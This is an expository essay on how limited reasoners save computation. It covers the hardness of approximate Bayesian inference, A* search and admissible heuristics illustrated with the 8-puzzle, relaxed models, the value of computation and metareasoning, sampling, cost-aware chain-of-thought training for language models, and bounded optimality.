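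An *absolute* approximation has to be within some fixed distance of the true probability, such as 0.1. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* notes that finding one is NP-hard for any permitted error below 0.5. A program that ignored the network and always answered 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5, so it is NP-hard to guarantee a better result than that program's.

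To see why, suppose the host had a fast program that always estimated probabilities to within 0.4. She uses it to estimate the probability that Ann comes, given that all the conditions hold. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability can't be zero, so some acceptable list includes Ann. If it is less, the true probability can't be one, so some acceptable list leaves her out. The host includes or excludes Ann accordingly, keeps that decision fixed, and does the same for Bob, then Carl, and so on. If an acceptable list exists, she ends up with one, and she can quickly check whether the final list is acceptable.

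Dagum and Luby showed that even randomised algorithms can't efficiently achieve either kind of approximation with high probability in every network, unless a widely believed conjecture about randomised computation is false. All these results concern the worst case, and Poole and Mackworth point out that real networks often have structure that a program can exploit. Huggins also reports that some restricted classes of network are much easier. But a reasoner that has to handle arbitrary networks can't rely on these easier cases, and CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* concludes that the only option is to simplify the problem.

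### What time-saving methods give up

Some methods save time without risking a worse answer. Suppose a chess program has found that one move, A, leads to a position worth at least 3 points if both sides play well. It then examines another move, B, and finds that the opponent has a reply that holds the program to 2 points. It can drop B without checking the opponent's other replies, because they can't raise B's value above 2. This method, called *alpha-beta pruning*, finds a move as good as a full search to the same depth would.

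How much pruning saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it tries the best ones first, it needs to evaluate only about 54,000 of the 729 million positions six turns ahead. A bad order may save almost nothing. Programmers therefore add rules for guessing which moves are promising, such as trying captures first. A wrong guess slows the search but doesn't change the result.

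Stored results are also safe. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same chess position, and a program that has saved the position's value doesn't have to work it out again. Like the table of Rubik's cube solutions, this uses memory to save time.

Other methods save more time but can't guarantee the right answer. One is the chess program's six-move limit, since its scores for the positions at the limit are only estimates. Another is sampling, which estimates a probability in a Bayesian network by simulating the network many times, keeping the runs that match the observations and counting how often the event of interest occurs in them. With about 100 matching runs, the estimate will be within 0.1 of the true probability roughly 95% of the time. But if only one run in a million matches the observations, the program needs about 100 million runs to get those 100. This is how sampling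 can work well on many networks without contradicting Dagum and Luby.

Approximate methods differ in what they guarantee. According to Poole and Mackworth, some return a range that certainly contains the true probability, and may narrow it if given more time. Sampling can give a limit that the error will probably stay within. *Variational* methods replace the network with the most similar one from a class that is easy to compute, with no guarantee that the result is good enough.

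Greedy choice means taking whatever looks best at each step and never reconsidering. Suppose a courier has three deliveries on the straight road that runs past her depot, one 2 km to the west and the others 1 km and 5 km to the east. If she always drives to the nearest remaining address, she goes 1 km east, 3 km back to the western address, 7 km to the far eastern one and 5 km home, a total of 16 km. If she started with the western address, she would drive 14 km.

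### A* search

A* (pronounced "A star") finds the shortest path to a goal, and it shows how a program can use an estimate and still guarantee a correct answer. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced it in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* to combine two approaches. Mathematicians had methods that always found the shortest path, but they paid little attention to computing time. AI researchers used special knowledge of a problem to search faster, but they usually could not guarantee the best result.

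A* gives each place *n* that it might explore next a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to *n*, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost of getting from *n* to the goal. Their sum, f(n), estimates the cost of a complete path through *n*. The algorithm repeatedly takes the place with the lowest f(n) and adds the places reachable from it in one step. It stops when the place with the lowest f(n) is the goal.

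Suppose a driver wants the shortest route to a city. One road leads to town C, 30 km away, and another to town D, 40 km away. In a straight line, C is 100 km from the city and D is 60 km from it. A* adds the road distance to each town to the straight-line distance remaining, which gives 130 km for C and 100 km for D, so it continues from D. If the road from D to the city is 75 km long, the whole route is 115 km, and A* can stop without exploring any road beyond C, because no route through C can be shorter than 130 km. If the road from D were 95 km long, the total would be 135 km, and A* would explore C before choosing a route.

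The method depends on straight-line distance never being longer than the road. An estimate that never exceeds the true remaining distance is called *admissible*, and Hart and colleagues proved that A* always finds a shortest path when its estimate is admissible. Suppose A* were about to stop with a path of length 12 when one of length 10 exists. Some place on the shorter path would still be waiting to be explored, and its score would be at most 10 because its estimate can't be too high, so A* would explore that place before accepting the longer path.

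Zero is always an admissible estimate when costs can't be negative, but with h = 0, A* explores places in order of their distance from the start, whether or not they lie towards the goal. A perfect estimate would lead it straight along a lowest-cost path. *Greedy search* uses h alone and ignores the cost already incurred. According to lecture notes from the University of San Francisco, it may return a path with a higher cost than necessary, and with some estimates it may fail to find any path.

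### A worked example: the 8-puzzle

The 8-puzzle is a three-by-three tray with eight numbered tiles and one empty square. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty square, and the aim is to reach a given arrangement in as few moves as possible. *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics* (Pearl, 1983) compares two estimates of the number of moves remaining. The *misplaced-tiles* estimate counts the tiles that are out of place. The *Manhattan-distance* estimate adds up the number of horizontal and vertical steps between each tile and its proper place.

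In Pearl's example, the rows of the starting board, from top to bottom and with a dot for the empty square, are 2 · 3, 1 8 4 and 7 6 5. The goal is 1 2 3, 8 · 4 and 7 6 5. Three first moves are possible:

| First move | Resulting board | Misplaced tiles | Manhattan distance | Moves actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile 2 right | · 2 3 / 1 8 4 / 7 6 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tile 8 up | 2 8 3 / 1 · 4 / 7 6 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
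| Tile 3 left | 2 3 · / 1 8 4 / 7 6 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each board is one move from the start, so A* adds 1 to its estimate. The boards score 3, 4 and 5 with the misplaced-tiles estimate, and 3, 5 and 5 with Manhattan distance. The second board's scores differ because tile 8 is two squares from its goal position but counts as only one misplaced tile. With either estimate, A* moves tile 2 first, then slides tile 1 up and tile 8 left to finish.

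The difference is larger on a well-shuffled board. An exercise from the University of Waterloo starts from 5 3 ·, 8 7 6 and 2 4 1, and has the goal 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 ·. Seven tiles are misplaced, and their distances from their goal positions add up to 16. The misplaced-tiles estimate can never exceed eight, however many moves a board needs.

Both estimates are admissible, so A* finds a shortest solution with either one, but it generates far fewer boards with Manhattan distance. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Solving Problems by Searching* reports a test on 1,200 random puzzles, 100 for each even solution length from 2 to 24 moves. The table gives the average number of boards generated for some of those lengths.

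| Length of shortest solution | With misplaced tiles | With Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 12 |
| 8 | 39 | 25 |
| 12 | 227 | 73 |
| 16 | 1,301 | 211 |
| 20 | 7,276 | 676 |
| 24 | 39,135 | 1,641 |

For puzzles that take 24 moves to solve, Manhattan distance reduces the work by a factor of about 24 compared with counting misplaced tiles. The number of boards still grows exponentially with both estimates, but more slowly with Manhattan distance. Russell and Norvig measure this growth with the *effective branching factor*, which is how many branches a uniform tree of the same depth would need at each step to contain as many boards as the search. Here it is 1.48 for misplaced tiles and 1.26 for Manhattan distance.

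They also tested a search with no estimate, which tries every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on. For 12-move puzzles they report an average of 3,644,035 boards, about 50,000 times as many as A* needs with Manhattan distance. The board count is probably a misprint, because the branching factor printed for the same search, 2.78, implies only about 330,000 boards. The true ratio is likely closer to 5,000.

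Manhattan distance works better than the misplaced-tiles count because it is never lower and never exceeds the number of moves remaining. Its estimates are therefore closer to the true number, so A* can rule out more boards. A higher admissible estimate is generally better if it doesn't take too long to compute. The exact number of remaining moves would be the best estimate, but a program would have to solve the puzzle to get it.

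### Where the estimates come from

Pearl wanted to explain how people invent such estimates and how a machine might do it. He proposes that these estimates come from solving a *relaxed* model, an easier version of the problem with some of its constraints dropped.

Lecture notes from Virginia Tech list three conditions for moving a tile from one square to another in the 8-puzzle: the tile must be on the first square, the second square must be free, and the two squares must be adjacent. Dropping the condition that the second square is free lets tiles slide over one another. Each tile can then take the shortest path to its goal square, and the total number of moves is the Manhattan distance. Dropping the adjacency condition as well lets tiles jump to any square, so each misplaced tile needs just one move, which gives the misplaced-tiles estimate.

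Estimates made in this way are admissible. Every solution to the real puzzle is also allowed in the relaxed one, so the shortest relaxed solution can't be longer than the shortest real one. Pearl thinks this explains why people find it easy to believe that Manhattan distance never overestimates, although nobody could check every board. They picture moving each tile with nothing in its way, and see that obstacles could only add moves.

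The same method works for the travelling salesman problem. Suppose the salesman has visited some of the cities and needs to estimate the length of the rest of the tour, which must be a single connected path without branches. If branches are allowed, the problem becomes finding the shortest network that connects the remaining cities, which takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of cities. If the path may instead break up into separate loops, the number of steps grows with the cube. Both versions can be solved efficiently, although the original problem is NP-hard.

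Dropping a constraint doesn't always make a problem easier. Pearl imagines an 8-puzzle in which tiles can also jump over one another across the main diagonals. Solutions may be shorter, but a program has more moves to consider at each step, so finding the best solution could take just as long. The useful relaxations tend to split a problem into parts that can be solved separately, as Manhattan distance does with the eight tiles. Pearl therefore proposes that a program keep dropping constraints until the problem splits this way, or nearly does.

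### Why a good estimate saves time without changing the answer

An estimate such as Manhattan distance looks like extra knowledge about the puzzle, and AI researchers often describe heuristics this way. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) defined a heuristic as a piece of knowledge that suggests which actions are plausible and which to avoid. He saw such knowledge as the way to control combinatorial explosion.

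The rules already imply that tile 8 needs at least two moves to get home. A program that knew the rules and had unlimited computation would gain nothing from being told this, because A* finds an equally short solution with h = 0. The estimate fails the free-computation test and passes the full-knowledge test, so it is a time-saving heuristic, even though it consists entirely of true statements about the puzzle. It lets the program use a consequence of the rules before it spends time searching boards that this consequence rules out.

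The road example is less clear-cut. A table of road lengths is enough to determine the shortest route, but as Pearl notes, a program that has only the table can't identify which towns lie in the wrong direction. Someone must also give it the towns' positions. These positions are additional information about the world, but they only save time, because an exhaustive search of the table would find the same route without them.

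The guarantee depends on the information being right. Suppose the driver wants the fastest route and estimates the remaining time by assuming that nobody can travel faster than 50 km/h. One route takes an hour and three quarters. Another takes half an hour to reach a motorway, then covers 100 km at 100 km/h, for a total of an hour and a half. A* gives the motorway junction a score of two and a half hours, so it returns the slower route. The estimate contains a false assumption about the world, and a faster computer running the same search would make the same mistake sooner. Manhattan distance can't go wrong like this because it follows from the puzzle's rules.

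### Can one method generate heuristics for any problem?

Straight-line distance helps a driver but not someone planning a dinner. If every kind of problem needs its own heuristics, it is puzzling that people cope so well with unfamiliar problems. Lenat met a similar difficulty with AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using 243 heuristic rules. AM started from set theory and defined the natural numbers and prime numbers, but began to get stuck in more advanced number theory. Lenat concluded that a fixed set of heuristics becomes less useful as a subject develops, and that a program needs to use its existing heuristics to discover new ones.

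John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that relaxing constraints, or temporarily ignoring some of them, is a general way to generate heuristics. His example is a trip to the grocery store. The shopper needs enough time, a store near her route, petrol in the car and a way to get frozen food home before it melts. She first ignores everything except time and finds a gap in her calendar, which rules out most plans. Then she brings back the other constraints one by one. The same procedure would work for a holiday or a medical appointment, so she doesn't need separate heuristics for each.

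Wentworth also observes that good heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a crowded calendar should start with the time for almost anything she plans, while someone with free afternoons but no car might do better to start with the place. The shopper's method therefore relies on knowing which constraints are usually tight in her life. If she starts with the wrong one, she may have to revise her plan several times, but she will notice the problem when she brings the other constraints back.

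One objection to Wentworth's account is that it doesn't explain how the shopper solves the smaller problems, which may still take trial and error. He accepts that some trial and error remains, but replies that it becomes hopeless mainly when a problem has many parts that can vary together, so most of the difficulty is in reducing a large problem to small ones. Ten choices with ten options each have ten billion combinations, but if the choices can be made separately, there are only a hundred options to check. This answers the objection only when the problem can be split into parts that can be solved separately. If every choice affects all the others, a version with fewer constraints may be a poor guide to the full problem, and the method doesn't guarantee a relaxed version that is both easy and informative.

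Wentworth also doesn't count stored solutions as heuristics, because they speed up a search without steering it. A reader of his argument replied that removing constraints and reusing a stored solution both replace a hard problem with a related easier one. Alpha-beta pruning shows that the line between steering a search and speeding it up is hard to draw, since a stored value for one move can let a program skip replies to the next.

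## How can a reasoner decide when to stop thinking?

A good estimate lets a chess program search more efficiently, but at some point the program still has to stop and move. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) describes the same difficulty for a tournament player. She has looked at a few lines, and moving her c-pawn seems best, but she isn't sure. She could move the pawn now and save her time for later, check the pawn move more carefully, study a bishop move that looks nearly as good, or search the board for something she has missed. The rules of chess determine which move is best, but they don't determine whether she should spend ten minutes finding it.

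*Metareasoning* is choosing which computations to perform and when to stop. In the 1960s a few researchers began to treat this choice as a decision like any other. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that a chess program should choose what to analyse by how much the analysis was likely to improve its move. In 1971 he distinguished two kinds of rationality. An agent with *type I* rationality maximises expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) without counting the time and effort that thinking takes. An agent with *type II* rationality also takes these into account.

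### What a computation is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made the idea exact around 1990 by defining the *value of computation*. For an agent that will perform one computation and then act, it is:

VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c)

Here b stands for the agent's present beliefs, c for the computation, and b′ for the agent's beliefs afterwards. U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a given beliefs b, and "max" means the highest value over the available actions. E is the average over the results the computation might give. So the value of a computation is the expected utility of the best action after it, minus the expected utility of the best action now, minus the cost of the computation.

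Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth either 5 or 13 with equal probability. B is worth 9 on average, so without further thought the agent should take A and get 10. Now suppose a computation would reveal B's true worth. The agent would then take B if it is worth 13 and A if B is worth 5, for an expected result of 11.5, an improvement of 1.5. The computation is therefore worth doing only if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 1.5.

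A computation is valuable only if it might change what the agent does. If B were worth either 5 or 9, the agent would take A whatever the result, so the computation would have no value even though it would resolve the same kind of uncertainty.

Whether to keep thinking also depends on the stakes. If every payoff in the first example were ten times larger, the computation would improve the result by 15, far more than the 2 lost by computing. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) measures the benefit of computation as a change in the value of the agent's whole situation, which depends on the problem, the stakes, and what the agent would do by default.

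The formula applies whether or not the result of c follows from what the agent already knows, so it covers both a chess player analysing a move and a house-hunter visiting another house. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, illustrate this with a robot that can dig at one of three sites. The first site has a 1/8 chance of gold (worth 5), the second a 1/2 chance of silver (worth 3) and the third a 1/2 chance of copper (worth 2). Finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. The robot has five hours to test the sites. The silver test takes three hours and the other two take two hours each. The silver and copper tests are always right, and the gold test is right 14 times out of 15.

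The best plan is to test for silver first. If there is silver, the robot should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver and finding it would not change where the robot digs. If there is no silver, it should test for copper, which is much more likely to be there than gold. The robot lacks information, but the same calculation would apply to a program choosing which of three plans to analyse. The free-computation test distinguishes the two cases, because with unlimited computation the program would not need to choose, but the robot would still have to decide what to test.

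### Algorithms that can stop at any time

An agent can stop early only if it already has a usable answer. In 1988 Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term *anytime algorithm* for a procedure that can give an answer whenever someone interrupts it and tends to give a better one the longer it runs. Many chess programs search one move ahead, then two, then three. When time runs out, they play the best move from the last search they finished. Repeating the shallow searches adds little time, because each search takes much longer than the one before.

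Some procedures need to know their time limit in advance and produce no answer if they stop sooner. Shlomo Zilberstein and Stuart Russell found a general way to turn these into anytime algorithms by running the procedure for one second, then restarting it with two seconds, then four, then eight. If it is interrupted at any point after the first run finishes, it can return the answer from the last completed run, which had at least a quarter of the total time.

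A *performance profile* describes how good an algorithm's answer is after each amount of running time. Suppose a courier's computer keeps improving her route while she waits. The first minute of planning saves 8 minutes of driving, the second saves 4, the third 2, the fourth 1 and the fifth half a minute. She should leave after three or four minutes, because the fourth minute of planning saves only as much time as it takes, and the fifth saves less.

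Deciding when to stop is harder when several problems share the same computing time. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper that receives its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. Its computer can save money by improving the standard route in any of the cities. With five hours of computing, the most it can save is 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours it could save 4 units, but only by spending all six on the third city and none on the other two.

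The computer could give each minute to the city that would gain most from it if each additional minute brought a smaller improvement than the last. But Conitzer and Sandholm point out that many algorithms start with a setup phase that brings no improvement, and an algorithm that has stopped making improvements may make more when it switches to another method.

### A decision process whose actions are computations

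The formula above covers a single computation, but most thinking takes many steps, and the result of one can affect which should come next. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) describes such thinking as a *metalevel decision process*. Its states are the agent's beliefs rather than states of the world, and its actions are computations that change those beliefs. Each computation carries a fixed penalty. The agent can also stop and take the option that then looks best. A good policy maximises the expected value of the chosen option minus the expected total penalty for the computations.

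One of their examples, with numbers added for the payoffs, shows how this works. Success is worth 100 points. Option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent considers the two rates equally likely. The agent can simulate B once and see a success or a failure, but doing so subtracts half a point.

If the agent chooses immediately, it can expect 50 points. It does best to keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. It then has a four in five chance of being right about B. On average, it runs 3.6 simulations, which reduce its score by 1.8 points, and chooses an option worth 55 points, so it can expect 53.2 points overall.

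A simpler approach is to treat every computation as if it were the last. An agent following this *one-step-ahead* policy, also called myopic or greedy, runs the first simulation because a success would raise B's expected worth to 55.6 points. But it stops after one success, because no single further result could give it a reason to switch to A. A second success would confirm that B is better, and a failure would only make A and B look equally good again. Two failures in a row would justify switching, but the policy takes only the next result into account. The agent's expected score is only 52.3 points.

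Hay and colleagues proved that this policy may stop too early but never too late, because whenever it would perform a computation, the best policy would also perform one. Its decision to stop is correct if it would also stop after every possible series of further results. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, add that the policy is optimal when every computation brings less improvement than the one before. They give the example of an official deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. One reassuring simulation may not be enough to justify leaving people where they are, but two or three might be.

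The best policy also can't run more than about 17 simulations on average. Knowing for certain which kind of option B is would be worth about 8.3 points to the agent, and each simulation subtracts half a point, so a higher average would lose more points than perfect information is worth.

On a particular occasion, though, the agent may spend more on the decision than it could ever gain from it. When it has seen equal numbers of successes and failures, the next two simulations cancel out with probability 4/9, which returns it to exactly the same beliefs. (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, apparently by mistake.) If thinking was worthwhile before, it still is, because the points already spent can't be recovered. The chance of remaining undecided after 20 simulations is only about 1 in 3,300, but no number of simulations makes it zero.

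Programs that play Go show why the metalevel process needs its own theory. They choose moves by simulating many possible games, and in 2006 researchers began using a method called UCT to decide which games to simulate. UCT is based on the theory of how a gambler can learn which slot machine pays best without losing too much money on the others. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT avoids weak-looking moves more than it should. It also has no rule for when to stop. Hay and colleagues improved play in Go by using the value of information to choose the first move of each simulation and UCT for the choices further down the search tree.

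Deciding when to stop is harder when searching a tree of moves, because a computation there changes present beliefs and also makes new computations possible further down (*Search as Computation Allocation*, 2026). In chess, analysing a sacrifice may reveal nothing useful in itself but lead to the position where the winning attack becomes visible. A program that looks only one computation ahead would assign no value to that analysis.

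### How many samples are enough?

People often seem to stop thinking very early. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked in *One and Done?* how early people should stop if they think by *sampling*, which means imagining possible states of the world in proportion to their probability. For example, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might imagine one way traffic could be today and take whichever route would be faster in that case. She could also imagine several traffic patterns and choose the route that is faster in most of them.

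Let p be the probability that the bridge is faster. If the driver takes a single sample, she chooses the bridge with probability p and is then right with probability p. She chooses the tunnel with probability 1 − p and is then right with probability 1 − p. Her overall chance of being right is p² + (1 − p)². With unlimited samples she would know p and always choose the route more likely to be faster, so she would be right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

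The driver doesn't know p in advance, so we assume that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The averages of p² and (1 − p)² are then both 1/3, so a driver who takes one sample is right 2/3 of the time. With unlimited samples, the driver is right 3/4 of the time, because the larger of p and 1 − p is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1. A blind guess is right half the time. The first sample therefore provides two thirds of the improvement possible from sampling.

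Suppose each sample takes one second, acting on a decision takes ten seconds, and the agent makes such decisions for an hour.

| Samples per decision | Decisions right | Right decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 180 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 218 |
| 3 | 70% | 194 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 171 |

Two samples are no better than one, because when they disagree the agent has to guess. One sample gives the most right decisions per hour here, and on these assumptions it remains best until acting takes about 39 times as long as sampling. If acting takes less than three times as long as sampling, the agent should guess without sampling, though Vul and colleagues put that threshold at about two. When a wrong answer loses a point, guessing gains nothing on average, and one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. Vul and colleagues reached similar conclusions for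 choices among up to 32 options, although more options require more samples.

They also show that more thinking is worthwhile mainly for problems of medium difficulty. Someone throwing a ball of paper from the Empire State Building at a bin on the ground has no reason to aim carefully, because where it lands will depend on chance. Someone holding the paper an inch above a large bin has no reason to aim carefully either, because she can't miss. Aiming is worth the time when the bin is across the room.

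This could explain the behaviour in Simon's experiment with the two symbols. An agent that took one sample before each guess would name each symbol about as often as it occurs, as people did. Simon thought people were looking for patterns, but on Vul and colleagues' account, they were saving time by thinking only briefly.

To test their account, Vul and colleagues looked at 25 earlier experiments of this kind. They estimated how many samples people used and compared this with how much people could gain by always naming the more common symbol. When there was more to gain, people behaved as if they took more samples, with a correlation of 0.61. This fits the idea that people adjust their thinking to the stakes, but it doesn't rule out Simon's explanation, since people might also give up looking for patterns when they have more to lose from a mistake. The evidence is also limited because Vul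 and colleagues inferred the number of samples from people's choices, and the experiments differed in many other ways.

The calculation assumes that the agent can draw samples from the right probabilities, which can take a lot of computation when the evidence is unusual. It also assumes that another decision of the same kind is always waiting, so that time spent on one is lost to the next. Someone deciding whether to have an operation doesn't have a series of such decisions waiting, and so has good reason to take more than one sample.

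### Does deciding how to think require another decision?

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation. The agent choosing between A and B had to average over the possible results before it could know whether to look into B. Deciding first whether that calculation was worth doing would have required another calculation, and so on without end. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage asked whether the theory of rational choice could account for the effort of thinking or whether trying to do so would lead to a paradox. He suspected a paradox but could not prove it, according to a draft quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

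In practice, metareasoning can be very hard. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that dividing time among several anytime algorithms, as the newspaper has to, is NP-hard even if the computer knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save. Their proof uses the *knapsack problem*, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits into a bag. If every route takes some computing time before it yields any savings, choosing which routes to work on is like choosing which items to pack. They note that fast methods may still exist when the numbers involved are small, so the newspaper could probably solve the problem for three cities.

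Their other results don't depend on how algorithms improve over time. Deciding which options to evaluate first is NP-hard even if a single test reveals each option's value and only three values are possible. Choosing tests to find out the state of the world can be harder still. Sezener reports a 2015 proof by Christopher Lin and colleagues that, for a broad class of problems, finding the best way to reason is harder than the original problem.

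An agent that metareasoned perfectly could therefore do worse than one that didn't metareason at all, because it would often reach the same answer later. Sezener argues that *some* metareasoning can do better than either. The one-step-ahead policy, for example, gained 2.3 points in the simulation with a very simple calculation.

A learned policy can do better without taking much longer. Callaway and colleagues observe that the benefit of continuing to think is usually at least the benefit of one more computation and at most the benefit of knowing everything relevant, both of which are easier to calculate. Their program estimates the value of a computation as a weighted combination of these two benefits and the benefit of knowing everything about the options that the computation concerns, minus a penalty for performing it. It finds good weights by practising on many problems in advance.

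The learned policy was tested on choices among two to five options with unknown chances of success, with a penalty for each simulation. Averaged over different penalties, it scored 0.654, which was 99.1% of the best possible score. The one-step-ahead policy scored 0.60, and a policy that always ran as many simulations as possible scored 0.20.

Those scores leave out the time the policy takes to run, so Callaway and colleagues included it in a simulated tornado warning. An official has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a badly hit city. Each weather simulation covers one city and takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy takes at most a few thousandths of a second to choose the next city, so even a very cautious allowance for this time reduces the number of simulations by at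 most one. The policy led to better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities.

The tornado is hypothetical, and the result doesn't count training time. Leaving out training time is reasonable for a policy that will make thousands of decisions, but not for one that will make a single decision. The method also requires an accurate model of what each computation does, and the time needed to calculate the exact benefit of perfect knowledge grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities.

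Even so, learned policies are a good practical answer to the regress objection. The agent doesn't have to justify every decision about how to think, because at some level it can follow a rule that has worked before. These policies don't achieve type II rationality in the strict sense, since nobody has shown that the rule is the best one available once the time and computation spent on thinking are counted. A later approach avoids this difficulty by optimising the whole program instead of each decision.

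People probably rely on learned rules too. Callaway and colleagues cite IBM's figures for the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov. The computer evaluated 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about three, yet he lost by only one point, 3.5 to 2.5. He came so close only because he was extremely good at choosing what to think about. There is some evidence that people learn by trial and error which kinds of thinking are useful.

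### Training language models to weigh the cost of reasoning

A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It often answers hard questions better if it first writes a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps. Each token in the chain takes computation, so the model, like the chess player, needs a way to decide when to stop thinking.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to take this cost into account. They gave every chain of thought a score based on the value of computation:

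score = log P(answer | question and chain) − log P(answer | question) − γ × length

P is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and γ sets the penalty for each token. Because the score uses logarithms, raising the probability from 20% to 80% increases the score as much as raising it from 2% to 8%. A chain that leaves the probability unchanged gets a negative score, however sensible it looks, just as looking into option B was worthless when B could not beat A.

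The value of computation is a forecast, but this score is calculated using the correct answer, which the model won't have in use. Training is meant to get the model to write high-scoring chains of thought without needing the score. For each question, the model wrote four chains. De Sabbata and colleagues kept those that scored above the average for that question and trained the model to write more like them. They repeated this for five rounds, using 4,096 questions on school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

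They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on reasoning chains of any length that lead to correct answers. Both methods used the same two Meta models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Model and method | Accuracy (rescaled) | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| 3 billion, cost-aware training | 50.1% | 171 |
| 8 billion, STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
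| 8 billion, cost-aware training | 63.5% | 146 |

The cost-aware models wrote 23% and 32% fewer tokens. Their gains in accuracy are less certain because the margins of error overlap. De Sabbata and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned when to think or only to write less. They called a question easy if the original model could answer it without a chain of thought, and hard if it couldn't. The smaller model's chains were up to 50% shorter on easy questions, and the difference between easy and hard questions was larger than with STaR. So the models had learned something about when reasoning helps, without calculating the value of each step.

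These were small models working on short problems. The reasoning models that OpenAI and DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and 2025 write much longer chains and are typically rewarded in training for reaching the right answer. De Sabbata and colleagues observe that methods for training models to reason, or for making them more efficient, often change the amount of computation for every question, easy or hard. In other systems, the user has to judge how much thought a question deserves and set a limit before the model starts.

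## What is the best program for a limited machine?

A policy for when to stop thinking is only one part of an agent's program, and both the policy and the rest of the program take time to run. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) therefore proposed judging the program as a whole. On their view, the best program for a machine is the one that gets the best results when that machine runs it, whether the program plans ahead, reasons about its own reasoning, or just reacts.

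### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four standards that a designer could set for an intelligent system.

*Perfect rationality* means always taking the action with the highest expected utility given what the agent has observed so far. This requires instant computation, though not omniscience, so no real agent achieves it except in trivial environments.

*Calculative rationality* means eventually finding the action that would have been best when the agent started thinking. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game meets this standard, although it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Much of early AI theory aimed at calculative rationality and left programmers to find speed-ups afterwards. Russell and Subramanian doubt that such designs are good starting points for fast programs, though they admit they can't prove it.

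*Metalevel rationality* means choosing the best series of computations before each action. It corresponds to Good's type II rationality, as Russell and Subramanian read him. Its weakness is that it leaves out the computation needed to find the best series, which leads to the regress described earlier.

A program has *bounded optimality* if it performs at least as well as any other program the same machine could run in the same environments.

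Perfect and metalevel rationality can require something no program can do, and a calculatively rational program can still be useless. In tournament chess, a program that always works out the perfect move before playing will lose on time, even though every move it finishes calculating is right. Designers control a machine's actions and thoughts only through its program, so it makes sense to compare programs.

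This change can alter which behaviour is rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a single round, each player always does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If unlimited reasoners play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect throughout. They will defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. But Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that two programs with limited memory can cooperate almost throughout and still be in equilibrium. In the simplest case, a program can't count the rounds, so it can't identify the last one.

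### The definition

Russell and Subramanian write M for the machine and L_M for the finite set of programs it can run. **E** is a set of environments in which the agent might find itself, p(E) is the probability of each one, and U is the utility of everything that happens there. The value of a program *l* is its expected utility:

V(*l*, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × U(what happens when M runs *l* in E)

A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest value in the set:

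*l*_opt = argmax V(*l*, M, **E**), over all *l* in L_M

At each time step, the machine running the program takes in an observation, executes a limited number of instructions, updates its memory and produces an action, which may be to do nothing if the program is still working. The environment keeps changing in the meantime, so slow computation lowers a program's value even without a separate penalty for it.

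The definition also stops the regress. If a program spends time deciding how to think, that time is part of its running time, so it is already counted in V. The designer still has to find the program, but does so before the agent starts work.

A limited machine can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them is bounded-optimal. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory, for example, can hold 2⁶⁷˒¹⁰⁸˒⁸⁶⁴ different programs. At least one of them would get the best expected results in chess tournaments, but nobody knows which. The best program may also be inelegant. Russell and Subramanian cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who concluded that the best procedure for selecting a philosophy department's PhD students might be neither elegant nor illuminating.

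### A machine that sorts letters

Russell and Subramanian chose a much smaller problem in which to prove that a program is bounded-optimal. A mail-sorting machine scans each envelope, reads the postcode and sends the letter to a bin. It scores 1 for the right bin, 0 for the wrong bin and something in between for the reject bin. When a signal announces the next letter, the machine must deal with the current one immediately to avoid a jam.

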